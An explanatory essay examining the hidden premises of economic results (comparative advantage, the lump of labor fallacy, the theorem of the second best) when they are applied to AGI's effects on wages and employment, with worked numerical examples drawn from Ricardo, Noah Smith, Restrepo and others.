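# Hidden assumptions in the economic theorems cited about AI risk

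## What an economic theorem promises and what it takes for granted

People on every side of the debate about advanced AI cite general economic results about trade, work, prices and bargaining. The most often cited are comparative advantage, the lump of labor fallacy, Baumol effects, the welfare theorems, the Coase theorem and the efficient market hypothesis. All of them depend on conditions that the people citing them seldom list. Some of these conditions are so familiar that they hardly look like conditions, such as the fact that nobody can copy a skilled worker.

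When someone fears that AI will become better than people at everything and leave them without work, economists typically reply with comparative advantage. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the usual version. If Betty spends all her time on one crop, she can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty has an absolute advantage in both crops, meaning she needs fewer resources than Adam to grow either. But Betty gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, and Adam gives up four. Those carrots are the banana's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. Betty therefore has the comparative advantage in bananas and Adam has it in carrots, and both can eat more if they specialize and trade. If an AI takes Betty's place, the example seems to show that people will have work however good AI becomes.

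The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumptions that Adam owns his land and his time, that Betty buys his carrots instead of taking them, that both know what they want to eat, and that there is only one Betty, with limited hours in her day.

These arguments are usually about AI more capable than the systems now on sale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do every kind of economically useful work that people do. Transformative AI is a broader term for AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do every job. Both need compute, the computing capacity AI runs on, which economists treat as a scarce input to production, like land or steel.

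### Theorems and their premises

The proof of an economic theorem guarantees that the conclusion follows if the premises hold. Whether the premises hold in a particular economy is an empirical question that the proof can't settle.

Not everything on the list above is a theorem, but comparative advantage, the Coase theorem and the welfare theorems are deductions. The Coase theorem concerns harms such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbor's laundry. If bargaining costs nothing and the legal rights are clear, the factory and the neighbor will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them holds the rights. The welfare theorems link competitive markets to Pareto efficient outcomes, in which no change could help one person without hurting another. An observation can show that a valid deduction does not apply, but it cannot refute the deduction.

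Baumol effects combine a model with an empirical pattern. The model describes an economy in which some sectors improve faster than others, and the pattern, which could stop, is that slow sectors such as teaching and nursing grow more expensive over the years. The efficient market hypothesis holds that the prices of shares and bonds already reflect the available information. It may be false, or true of only some markets. "Lump of labor" is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work to share out. Showing that an argument relies on this belief refutes the argument, but its conclusion may still be true.

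The premises behind these results fall mostly into four kinds.

- The enforcement premise: property and contracts have protection against force, theft and breach. A baker fills the shop window with bread because passers-by will pay for it.
- The ownership premise: the people concerned own themselves and have assets to trade or live on. Cheaper bread helps only a customer who has some money.
- The rationality premise: the parties know what they want, are well informed and act on it. Someone who buys a used car without knowing about the cracked engine can lose by a deal that looked like a bargain.
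- The technology premise: some input stays scarce, or some work stays beyond machines. A taxi driver can charge for driving as long as the car cannot drive itself.

Transformative AI could disturb all four. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that most models assume secure property, although property rights are often rows in a database and depend on a state's power to enforce them. The essay also compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds, whose parents can usually change what the children want. Economists have begun to list such assumptions too. *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), a lecture by the Australian government minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, covers eight major assumptions of economics that AI may upset, including stable preferences and comparative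 advantage.

### Checking a result against AI

Anyone who meets an economic result in an argument about AI can check it in five steps:

1. State the conclusion that the speaker draws about AI.
2. State the theorem, model or hypothesis exactly.
3. List its premises.
4. Ask which of them AI would plausibly change.
5. Ask whether a weaker version still holds without them.

Hendrickson concludes that nobody need fear a future in which machines do everything and people have no jobs. The theorem of comparative advantage shows that two parties with different opportunity costs can both have more by trading than by producing alone. Wages do not appear in it, and it does not guarantee that Adam's share will be enough to live on. Hendrickson also argues from complementarities in production, but comparative advantage by itself is far from enough to support the conclusion.

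Step four invites a mistake of logic. Consider two lines:

> If it rained last night, the street is wet.
> It did not rain last night.

We can't conclude that the street is dry, because a water main may have burst. In the same way, suppose a model shows that wages stay high as long as there is some work machines cannot do, and AGI then does all of it. The proof that wages stay high no longer applies, but nobody has yet proved that they fall. People who expect disaster need premises of their own, and those have to go through the same five steps.

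Several doubtful premises together can quickly weaken an argument. The LessWrong essay imagines an analysis that makes ten crucial assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being true. The analysis then holds in about 0.6 percent of possible futures, since 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.006. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which they rarely are. It gives only the chance that the argument applies, and the conclusion could be true for other reasons. A conclusion can also survive the failure of a premise it doesn't need. One commenter raised a related objection and asked for clear cases of models whose conclusions actually fail. Predictions of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, seemed to the commenter to hold even if AI systems become consumers or influence what people want.

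Leigh's lecture has a good example of step five. Economists usually infer what makes people better off from what they choose. That inference becomes less reliable if an AI adviser helps to form the preferences behind the choice. Leigh concludes that this narrows the conditions under which economists can use the method without qualification, but does not invalidate it.

### Whether false assumptions matter

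Many economists would object to the whole procedure. Milton Friedman gave the classic form of the objection in 1953. He argued that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that a good theory explains much with little because it leaves most of reality out. In his view, the assumptions only need to be close enough for the purpose at hand, and they should be tested by whether the theory's predictions come true. For example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations of motion. Similarly, firms behave as if they calculated the most profitable output, because firms that stray far from it tend to go out of business.

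Friedman's own example from physics shows that this defense requires testing where a theory works. A body in a vacuum falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the ball falls through air. It is very inaccurate for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet. People have to drop things and measure to find out which cases fit the formula, because knowing that the air pressure at sea level is 15 pounds per square inch does not tell them.

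Nobody has yet tested these theories on anything like AGI. Two centuries of mechanization eventually brought more and better-paid work, and economists who predicted this have earned some credit. But all of those machines left a great deal of human work undone, and whether the same theories would hold for AGI is the point in dispute. Friedman allowed that a theory's success with one class of phenomena gives some reason to trust it with another, depending on how closely related the two are, and he treated that as a matter of judgment. An economist can therefore have some confidence in extending a theory from tractors to AGI, but judging how much requires comparing the two, which means examining the premises after all. Pessimists face a difficulty too. Friedman thought complaints about realism were largely beside the point unless the critic had a rival theory with better predictions, and nobody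 has a record of successful predictions about economies with AGI.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theorem of the second best raises a different difficulty. An economy must meet a list of conditions to reach an optimum, for example that price equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) in every market. If something blocks one condition, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even where it is possible.

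A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose buyers will take *Q* units of a chemical at a price of 10 − *Q* dollars. Each unit costs 2 dollars to make and does 4 dollars of damage to neighbors, for which the producer pays nothing. A monopolist earns most by selling 4 units at 6 dollars each, and the total gain to everyone, after subtracting the damage, is 8 dollars. If competitors enter, the price falls to 2 dollars, sales rise to 8 units, and the total gain drops to zero. The price now equals the producers' marginal cost, which is the textbook ideal, but the outcome is worse because the producers still do not pay for the damage. If the damage were 1 dollar a unit, competition would instead raise the total gain from 20 dollars to 24.

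Similarly, if companies that build AI do not bear the cost of the accidents they might cause, the usual case for competition does not establish that more competition among them is good. Whether a monopoly would be better depends on the size of the harm, as it does with the chemical. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has nonetheless argued that when the full optimum is out of reach, meeting the textbook conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejected this and held to the original result, that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context. If Lipsey is right, nobody can assume that an economy that meets nearly all the conditions of a welfare theorem will enjoy nearly all of its benefits, and economists would have to work out that weaker version of the theorem separately.

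### Does training in economics mislead people about AGI?

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the broadest charge against economists in this debate in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. He grants that textbook concepts are great for most purposes, but thinks they get in the way when the subject is AGI. His main example is "labor" and "capital". The words explicitly separate humans from everything else, but they also carry unspoken assumptions about how each behaves, and he argues that AGI would break those assumptions.

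The LessWrong essay of 2026 spells out some of these assumptions. People can manufacture, own and accumulate capital, while labor is what humans do and nobody can own it. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but decides very little and cannot learn a new task. A farmer can learn, but no one can double the number of farmers in a month. AGI might multiply like machinery but learn and make decisions like workers, and it is unclear whether people would own it or it would own itself.

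Whether economists classify AGI as capital or labor can determine whether their model predicts higher or lower wages. A common textbook production function is *Y* = *A* · *K*^(1/3) · *L*^(2/3), where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labor and *A* the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker, which here is ⅔ · *A* · (*K*/*L*)^(1/3). If AGI counts as capital and doubles *K*, the wage rises by 26 percent, but if the same machines count as labor and double *L*, the wage falls by 21 percent, at least until investment catches up. An economist who classifies AGI as capital out of habit has therefore built the wage increase into this model.

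Byrnes also objects that the market for AGI may have no equilibrium, that GDP is a poor measure of how much the world changes, and that textbooks focus on mutually beneficial trade even though a stronger party may gain more by killing the weaker one and taking its possessions.

One reader commented under the post that the real disagreement was about capability, since most economists, like most academics in other fields, doubt that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is likely within a decade or so. Another argued that economists leave out AI that launches coups or starts companies because they do not expect AI to be able or disposed to do such things, not because they are confused about capital. Byrnes answered that he did not object to economists who say openly that they do not expect AGI. He objected to those who never consider it, or whose forecasts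 assume, without saying so, that AI will stay roughly as it is. He also doubted that economists ignore AGI because it seems far off, since people readily discuss the climate in 2100.

Byrnes's account of what economics training does to people is based on his own conversations and reading. Some economists in the comments recognized their colleagues in it. Other readers observed that plenty of people outside economics share the blind spot, and Byrnes agreed that economists were no more to blame than other groups. The point about labor and capital does not depend on this psychology. There is also good evidence that assumptions about AI's capabilities greatly affect economic forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the prominent economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek. Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent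 over ten years, while Korinek's scenarios reach growth of 18 percent a year. The first disagreement the article identifies is over which jobs AI can automate.

Another reply, which the record supports, was that a growing group of economists does take AGI seriously. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "grand challenges" for the field, from income distribution to safety risks. In September 2025, a few weeks after Byrnes's post, the same three economists held a conference at Stanford and told participants to assume that transformative AI exists. Their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* presents the sixteen resulting studies, including one by Pascual Restrepo in which labor's share of income approaches zero. Models like this are not yet forecasts, however, and *The Curve & Economic Impacts of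 AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the need for more forecasts of AI's economic impacts first among five points that kept coming up in conversations at a conference called the Curve.

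## Comparative advantage: why the less able party still has work

Betty and Adam's carrots and bananas are a simple illustration of comparative advantage. Economists usually prove the principle with an older example about English cloth and Portuguese wine.

### Ricardo's four numbers

The example comes from *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), by the English economist David Ricardo. He supposed that a certain amount of cloth takes the labor of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and that a certain amount of wine takes 120 men in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labor for both goods, so it has the absolute advantage in both.

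Suppose England and Portugal each want one lot of cloth and one lot of wine. Each can make both, or England can make two lots of cloth and Portugal two lots of wine, and they can trade one lot of cloth for one lot of wine.

| | One lot of cloth | One lot of wine | Labor without trade | Labor with trade | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 | 20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 | 10 |

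Both countries end up with the same goods for less work because their opportunity costs differ. England gives up 1.2 units of cloth for each unit of wine it makes (120 divided by 100), while Portugal gives up only 0.89 (80 divided by 90). If England makes one unit of wine fewer and Portugal makes one more, together they have as much wine as before and 0.31 more units of cloth. Both do better than they would without trade at any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth per unit of wine.

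The same reasoning works for any two producers and any two goods, as long as the ratios differ. If Portugal were twice as good as England at both, the ratios would be equal and neither would gain from trade.

Historians disagree about what Ricardo was trying to show, but the proof is valid whatever he intended. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that Ricardo used the four numbers only to illustrate that labor does not determine the relative value of goods from different countries, and never meant them to measure the gains from trade.

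The theorem of comparative advantage shows that trade can raise total output, and that neither party need be worse off than it would be alone. Many people, such as office workers without land or tools, could produce very little alone, so a trade that improves slightly on that may still leave them hungry. The theorem also makes no comparison with how they lived before AI arrived.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the market wage can approach zero while the principle still holds. It cites as evidence the roughly one billion people in Africa who cannot afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

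### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs four premises, and each belongs to one or two of the kinds that economic theorems usually depend on.

| Premise | Kind | In Ricardo's example |
|---|---|---|
| Each party could live without trading | Ownership and enforcement | England has land and workers of its own, and keeps them if it refuses to trade |
| Each party has inputs that the other cannot redirect | Ownership and technology | English capital stays in England |
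| Trading costs less than it gains | Technology and rationality | Shipping is cheap, and merchants can judge the cloth they buy |
| The parties' numbers and skills are given | Technology | Portugal cannot produce extra workers at will |

The first premise, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* noted, is that both traders have the option of being left alone. The theorem compares trading only with not trading, so it does not rebut Byrnes's point about seizure.

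Ricardo stated the second premise explicitly. He thought that capital rarely moved abroad, because its owners distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving home. If it did move easily, he wrote, English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would gain from having both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal. In his example, the four lots take 390 men without trade and 360 with specialization, but would take only 340 if all four were made in Portugal. So when inputs can move, trade between the two countries no longer yields the most output.

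In Ricardo's example, the English workers could move to Portugal along with the capital. People cannot follow the land and energy that support them if those go to data centers. A reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* concluded that people would then have a comparative advantage only in theory. If AI can replace people perfectly and needs fewer physical resources, whoever controls those resources would produce more by using them to make AI than by using them to keep people alive. This argument assumes that people do not own the resources or cannot keep them.

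The last premise matters because a change in skills can end a trade. Ricardo wrote that if England found an easier way to make wine, or Portugal an easier way to make cloth, the trade "must immediately cease". In his day such changes were slow, and nobody could copy a skilled worker. A company with a trained AI model can run as many copies as it has chips for, and its next model may have a different pattern of strengths.

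### Noah Smith's argument about compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) used comparative advantage to argue that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better than them at every task. He begins with a venture capitalist called Marc, who types faster than his secretary but still hires the secretary, because an hour of typing would take an hour away from making deals. The arrangement depends on there being only one Marc. For AI, the equivalent of Marc's hours is compute, which AI needs and people do not, and which is limited at any given moment.

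In Smith's example, a unit of compute yields $1,000 if the AI uses it for an hour-long doctor's appointment and $2,000 if the AI uses it for electrical engineering. A human doctor yields $200 in an hour, and less in any other job. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but matching the human's hour would take a fifth of a unit of compute, which could earn $400 in engineering. Replacing the doctor would give up $400 of engineering work to gain $200 of medical work, so the human keeps the job.

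Smith said that this outcome was possible, perhaps even likely, but not guaranteed. It requires a constraint that limits AI but not people, such as compute. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. If companies could turn energy into compute without limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or food, much as cars crowded horses out of the cities. He doubted that this would happen, partly because of Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggested to him that scarcities other than energy limit the supply of compute.

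The blogger Steve Newman questioned this in an email exchange with Smith that same month (*Conversation with Noah Smith*). He pointed out that a single factory may grow more expensive while the world keeps building factories, of an older type if necessary. Smith agreed. They also agreed that people would be kept from poverty by a natural limit on making AI, an artificial one such as a cap on data centers' energy use, or some way of sharing the wealth. Without any of these, a large part of humanity could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced all human skills. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit.

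When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he complained that most people had taken him to promise good jobs no matter how capable AI became. He restated the condition and described the post as a case for some kind of legal limit on data centers, so that AI never uses up too much of the energy and land that people need. He thought the law might be milder than the hard cap Senator Bernie Sanders proposed. In this form, the argument depends on governments passing and enforcing such a law.

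Others make the same argument without this condition. The paper *What Will Remain for People to Do* gives three reasons why paid work would survive. One is that people would have a comparative advantage in some tasks, though not an absolute one. The other two are that customers may prefer a human and that some decisions may morally require one. These two do not depend on comparative advantage and could still hold if compute became very cheap.

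### What happens when compute gets cheaper

In Smith's example, compute is scarce enough that all of it goes to engineering. Suppose companies keep building data centers until a unit of compute costs $150. A unit used for doctoring yields $1,000, so clinics buy compute and AI starts to see patients. An hour of the human doctor's work still replaces a fifth of a unit, which now costs $30. If patients don't care whether a human or an AI treats them, no clinic will pay her more than $30 for that hour.

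She still has her comparative advantage and her work, but she now earns 85 percent less per hour. More generally, once a unit of compute costs less than $1,000, an hour of doctoring can pay at most a fifth of the price of a unit. She might earn more in another job where AI needs more compute to match her. For example, if an hour of nursing replaced half a unit, it could pay up to $75.

How well she could live on this depends on other prices, since cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 essay that doubts the principle should reassure us, thought the question was whether wages would fall faster than the prices of the things people want.

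Smith responded to the objection that compute will become too cheap for his argument to work. He argued that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and this demand drives up the value of AI's best uses. In his view, the opportunity cost of AI therefore keeps rising without limit.

The opportunity cost of using an AI does not fall to zero. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* claimed that it would, because someone who can copy an AI never has to choose between two tasks. But each copy needs chips to run on, and as long as chips are finite, using them for one task means giving up another.

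The doctor's pay, however, depends on whether the price of compute falls. Abundant compute lowers the price because the extra units go to less valuable uses, but it also raises incomes, which makes every use more valuable and pushes the price back up. Suppose buyers always spend the same share of their income on compute, and a unit starts at $2,000. If the amount of compute grows tenfold while incomes double, the price falls to $400 and the doctor can earn at most $80 an hour. If incomes also grow tenfold, the price stays at $2,000 and AI is still not used for doctoring. Smith's reply holds when demand for compute grows at least as fast as supply.

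*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) suggests that this is not the usual case. It models an economy in which AI can do all work and compute grows forever. In the version where a shortage of compute holds back automation, the value of a unit of compute falls continuously toward a floor above zero, so the opportunity cost neither disappears nor rises without limit. In another version, AI also does scientific research that makes every unit of compute more productive, so the value of a unit can keep rising, as Smith expects. These results assume that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

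Economists also disagree about whether compute can keep growing. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 article that uses the principle to reassure readers, concedes that cheap compute would lower the floor under wages. But it argues that chips are nearing their physical limits, with perhaps a 140-fold improvement in density left. A density limit restricts how much fits on one chip, but companies can still make more chips. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity could eventually grow from 10^21 operations per second to 10^54.

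A real limit on compute would strengthen Smith's argument. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take far more computation than mathematics. If physical work needs enough compute, people could keep doing it for a long time, and indefinitely if compute is bounded. The paper also finds that people could keep doing work that no amount of compute can do, but then AI would not be better than people at everything.

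In this example, a legal limit on data centers would protect the doctor's full $200 only if it kept the price of a unit of compute at $1,000 or more. Even then, better software could lower her pay. If a twentieth of a unit became enough to replace her hour, and AI did not improve at engineering, she could earn at most $100 even with compute still at $2,000 a unit. Software can improve quickly. Econlib reports that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, far more than chips alone improved.

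Smith also worried about the speed of such changes. If medical work went from people to AI and then back to people ten years later, the medical schools would have declined by then.

### When one partner is large enough to make everything

In Ricardo's setting, comparative advantage predicts that at least one of the two countries specializes. If the other country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. People often take the theory to mean that both sides specialize completely, with AI doing some jobs and people the rest, which Restrepo notes is a mistake.

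Suppose Portugal were a hundred times bigger and wanted 100 lots of cloth and 100 of wine. England's 220 men can make only 2.2 lots of cloth, so Portugal would still have to make nearly all its own. A lot of cloth takes 90 men in Portugal and a lot of wine takes 80, so cloth there is worth 1.125 lots of wine (90 divided by 80), and England can sell at that price. If England keeps one lot of cloth and sells the other 1.2, it gets 1.35 lots of wine, compared with the one lot it could have made at home.

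Portugal gains almost nothing, because it pays as much for English cloth as it would cost to make its own, so nearly all the benefit of the trade goes to England, the smaller country. This is partly good news for people facing a vast AI economy, since nothing in the theorem puts the smaller party at a disadvantage. But the price they get depends on AI's costs, as it did for the doctor when compute fell to $150. She does better than she would alone, but worse than when AI had no capacity to spare for patients.

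Restrepo also explains why specialization tends to break down as compute grows. In his slides, he imagines that AI makes bread and people make wine. The supply of bread grows with compute, while the supply of wine stays fixed because the number of people does. If wine is essential, its price eventually rises enough to make it profitable to use some compute for wine. People would remain the only producers of a good only if the economy could grow without more of it. He expects some such work to remain, perhaps in crafts or hospitality.

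By a rough measure, AI still had far less computing capacity than humanity in 2025. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI capacity that year at about 10^22 operations per second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a single human brain, so eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 800,000 times the capacity of all the AI hardware. The comparison is crude, because an AI may need much more or much less computation than a brain for the same job. Still, it suggests how Smith and Restrepo could both be right at different times. People might keep whole occupations while compute is scarce, and later share every essential occupation with AI.

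### When supervision costs more than the work is worth

Ricardo's proof leaves out transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. These costs can keep two parties from trading even when their opportunity costs differ.

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), AI researcher Katja Grace responds to the common remark that powerful AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, less than a human cleaner would cost. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AI can talk to people, so it would not face this obstacle. However, ants can do things that we cannot,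 and Grace accepts that people may eventually have nothing comparable to offer AI.

Even when both sides can talk, one may have to check the other's work. In the earlier clinic example, compute costs $150 a unit and an hour of the human doctor's work saves $30. If her mistakes could harm patients, and checking an hour of her work takes a third of a unit of compute, the checking costs $50. The clinic would lose $20 an hour even if she worked for free, so nobody gains from employing her as a doctor, even though she still has the comparative advantage in doctoring.

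Expensive compute protected her job in Smith's example, but it makes this problem worse because checking her work also uses compute. At $2,000 a unit, her hour of doctoring is worth $200, and supervision that takes a tenth of a unit would cost the same amount. Checking a doctor's notes may take far less compute than seeing the patient, in which case she keeps her job but the cost of supervision comes out of her pay. She could also work for patients who are willing to judge her work themselves.

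The effort of passing work back and forth already seems to influence what companies give to AI, although for now it is mostly people who check the AI's work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. A data scientist, for example, fetches data, analyzes it and drafts a report. If AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one.

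Suppose a data scientist could do an analysis in 20 minutes, while checking an AI's analysis would take 25. If the analysis were the only task, the human should do it. But if AI is going to write the report anyway, and the human will check the report, letting AI do the analysis too doesn't require a second check. It only makes the report more likely to be wrong, in which case the human has to start again. If that adds five minutes on average, AI should do the analysis, even though the human is better placed to do it.

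The paper then compares the model with records of which tasks people give to AI. AI tends to do several steps in a row, and it is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighboring steps. This fits the model, though other differences between the workflows could explain part of the pattern.

Coordination costs can also protect people. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes an economy of coders, writers and coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both coding and writing. In units where running one copy of an AI costs 1, each would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in a firm, because coordinators make everyone around them more productive. Human teams can therefore outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person. The paper also cites 2025 research in which teams of AI agents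 failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because information got lost between agents.

This protection would weaken if AI systems learned to work together better than people do. In the model, an AI firm past a certain threshold becomes more productive per worker as it grows, and such firms can suddenly displace human ones. A firm's ability to coordinate is the average of its members' abilities, so hiring a person would lower it, and the other members' output could fall by more than the person adds.

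## The lump of labor fallacy: who does the new work

Another common reply to people who fear for their jobs is that the amount of work has no limit. On this view, anyone who expects AI to use up the available work has committed the lump of labor fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that the amount of work is fixed, so whatever a machine or a newcomer does leaves less for everyone else.

David Schloss, who studied how British employers paid their workers, named the fallacy in 1891. His *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* describes a dockyard worker who made washers with a boring machine. The man made about twice as many when his employer paid him by the piece instead of by the day, and he felt guilty about it. "I am taking away the work of another man," he said. Schloss thought many workers held this "theory of the Lump of Labour", and he compared it to refusing machinery. He wrote that no clear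 thinker believes farmers should help the unemployed by giving up steam plows and scratching the ground with their fingers.

Economists often attribute this fallacy to people who do not hold it. Walker's *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing* shows that they have long accused campaigners for shorter hours, who have denied the charge for more than a century. Schloss himself favored an eight-hour day and treated the length of the working day as a separate question. The campaigners also had better arguments available, such as the economist Sydney Chapman's 1909 claim that rested workers often produce as much in fewer hours. Similarly, someone who worries about AGI can accept that work is unlimited and still doubt that people will do it.

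### How the rebuttal works

In a simple example, a family buys ten shirts a year. Each shirt takes two hours of labor at $20 an hour and, ignoring other costs, sells for $40. A new machine halves the labor, and competition brings the price down to $20. The shirtmakers lose ten hours of work, but the family now has $200 left over. If the family spends it on restaurant meals, it pays for ten hours of cooking at the same wage. Total work is unchanged, and the family has the meals as well as the shirts. If the price had not fallen, the factory's owner would have had the $200 to spend instead.

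The history of farming fits this account. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor 2015) reports that 41 percent of American workers worked in agriculture in 1900 and only 2 percent in 2000. Over the same century, total US employment grew from about 27 million to about 137 million. Food became cheaper, and people spent the savings on new kinds of goods and services.

Changes that take a century have many causes, so economists also study sudden changes. In 1980 Fidel Castro let Cubans leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 of them sailed to the United States. Around half settled in Miami and increased its labor force by 7 percent within months. In *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, David Card (1990) compared wages and unemployment in Miami with those in Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa. He found virtually no effect on Miami's less-skilled workers,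 including Cubans who had arrived earlier. George Borjas later argued that wages fell by 10 to 30 percent for men who had not finished high school. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt replied that much of this drop could come from a change in which men the survey sampled. Even if Borjas's figures are right, the number of jobs in Miami was not fixed.

The rebuttal to the lump of labor argument concerns the total number of jobs, but an unemployed shirtmaker may not be able to take a new job as a cook. In *Trade Unionism in the United States*, Hoxie (1917) accepted the rebuttal for society as a whole and in the long run, but objected that for the workers "there is no society as a whole". A particular group of workers can lose permanently from a change that creates as many jobs as it destroys.

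### The missing step

In the shirt example, the family's $200 paid for ten hours of human work because only a person could cook the meals. If a robot cooks them, the money goes to the robot's owner. The owner will spend it, perhaps on furniture that another robot makes. People may never run out of things to want, and each purchase provides income for someone, but none of that income has to be wages.

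The lump of labor rebuttal shows that there will always be more work. The conclusion that people will have jobs also requires the new work to need people, which is an assumption about what technology can do. For two centuries hardly anyone had to state this assumption, because a machine built for one job, such as a loom, could not switch to another, such as cooking.

A commenter on *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, a 2025 post by Steven Byrnes, gave an example of what could happen without this premise. In the example, an economy has a hundred AIs for every person, and every AI has work but no person does. If we count AIs as workers, the unemployment rate is about 1 percent. Someone can predict this outcome without believing that the amount of work is fixed.

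The example shows that such an economy is possible, not that it is likely, since a shortage of compute could still leave some of the work to people.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe more exactly how people have stayed employed. They treat production as a set of tasks. Automation displaces people from some tasks, and new tasks, such as programming computers, give them other work. Automation also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

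Take an economy with 100 tasks, each of which receives an equal share of spending. People do 60 of them and earn 60 percent of all income. If machines take over ten of the human tasks, people's share drops to 50 percent, and their total pay falls unless output grows by at least 20 percent. If ten new human tasks then replace ten of the oldest machine tasks, people earn 60 percent again.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced the demand for labor in the United States by about half a percent a year, and that reinstatement made up for nearly all of it. Between 1987 and 2017 displacement rose to 0.7 percent a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from labor's share of income in each industry, since nobody counts tasks directly. If these estimates are right, reinstatement had stopped keeping up with displacement well before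 modern AI.

The model assumes that people have the comparative advantage in new tasks. The number of tasks they hold then depends on how long they keep each one. If the economy creates two new tasks a year, people hold 60 tasks when machines take 30 years to master each one, and ten when machines take five years. An AI that mastered each new task in a month would leave people with an average of a sixth of a task out of the economy's 100, or less than 0.2 percent of income. Even if new tasks appeared ten times as fast, people would hold fewer than two.

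If AI learned new tasks as quickly as people do, people would have no head start. Once one copy of an AI has learned a task, the other copies can do it too, while each human trainee has to start from scratch. Employers would then give new work to whoever did it more cheaply. People might still get some of it if compute were scarce, and a tiny share of an enormous output could still be a good income, but neither protection would come from the creation of new tasks.

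### Tabarrok's case from history

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks history gives better grounds for confidence. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he points out that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, but workers have received 50 to 60 percent of output for at least 200 years. He attributes the apparent decline in that share since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as employers' health insurance.

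Tabarrok gives several reasons for this stability. Automation makes people richer, and they spend more on everything, including things that take a lot of labor. The printing press eliminated the most laborious part of producing a book, but readers bought so many more books that the number of authors grew enormously. Automation also encourages investment in machines that make each worker more productive, as computers did for secretaries and engineers. Sometimes a new machine, like the tractor, mainly replaces an older one. When automation leaves people idle, inventors can profit from technology that puts those people back to work.

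He expects critics to answer that earlier machines were narrow and AGI is not, and he replies that general intelligences have entered the labor market in large numbers before. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought tens or hundreds of millions of extra people into competition with the average worker. Many of these people were better than the least skilled workers at every task, but the least skilled workers specialized, traded with them and became much richer.

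Unlike AGI, each of these newcomers took many years to raise and needed food and housing, so none could work for long at a wage too low for other workers to live on. Their numbers also grew slowly. Even the Mariel boatlift, a one-time event, added only 7 percent to Miami's labor force. If AI companies added 7 percent every week, the labor force would be 34 times as large after a year.

One critic of the essay observed that if AGI were highly scalable and cost less than keeping a person alive, it would make human labor nearly worthless. A defender of Tabarrok replied that the best chess players still earn a living although computers beat them easily. But chess players earn a living because audiences want to watch people play, and few buyers care whether a person assembled their dishwasher.

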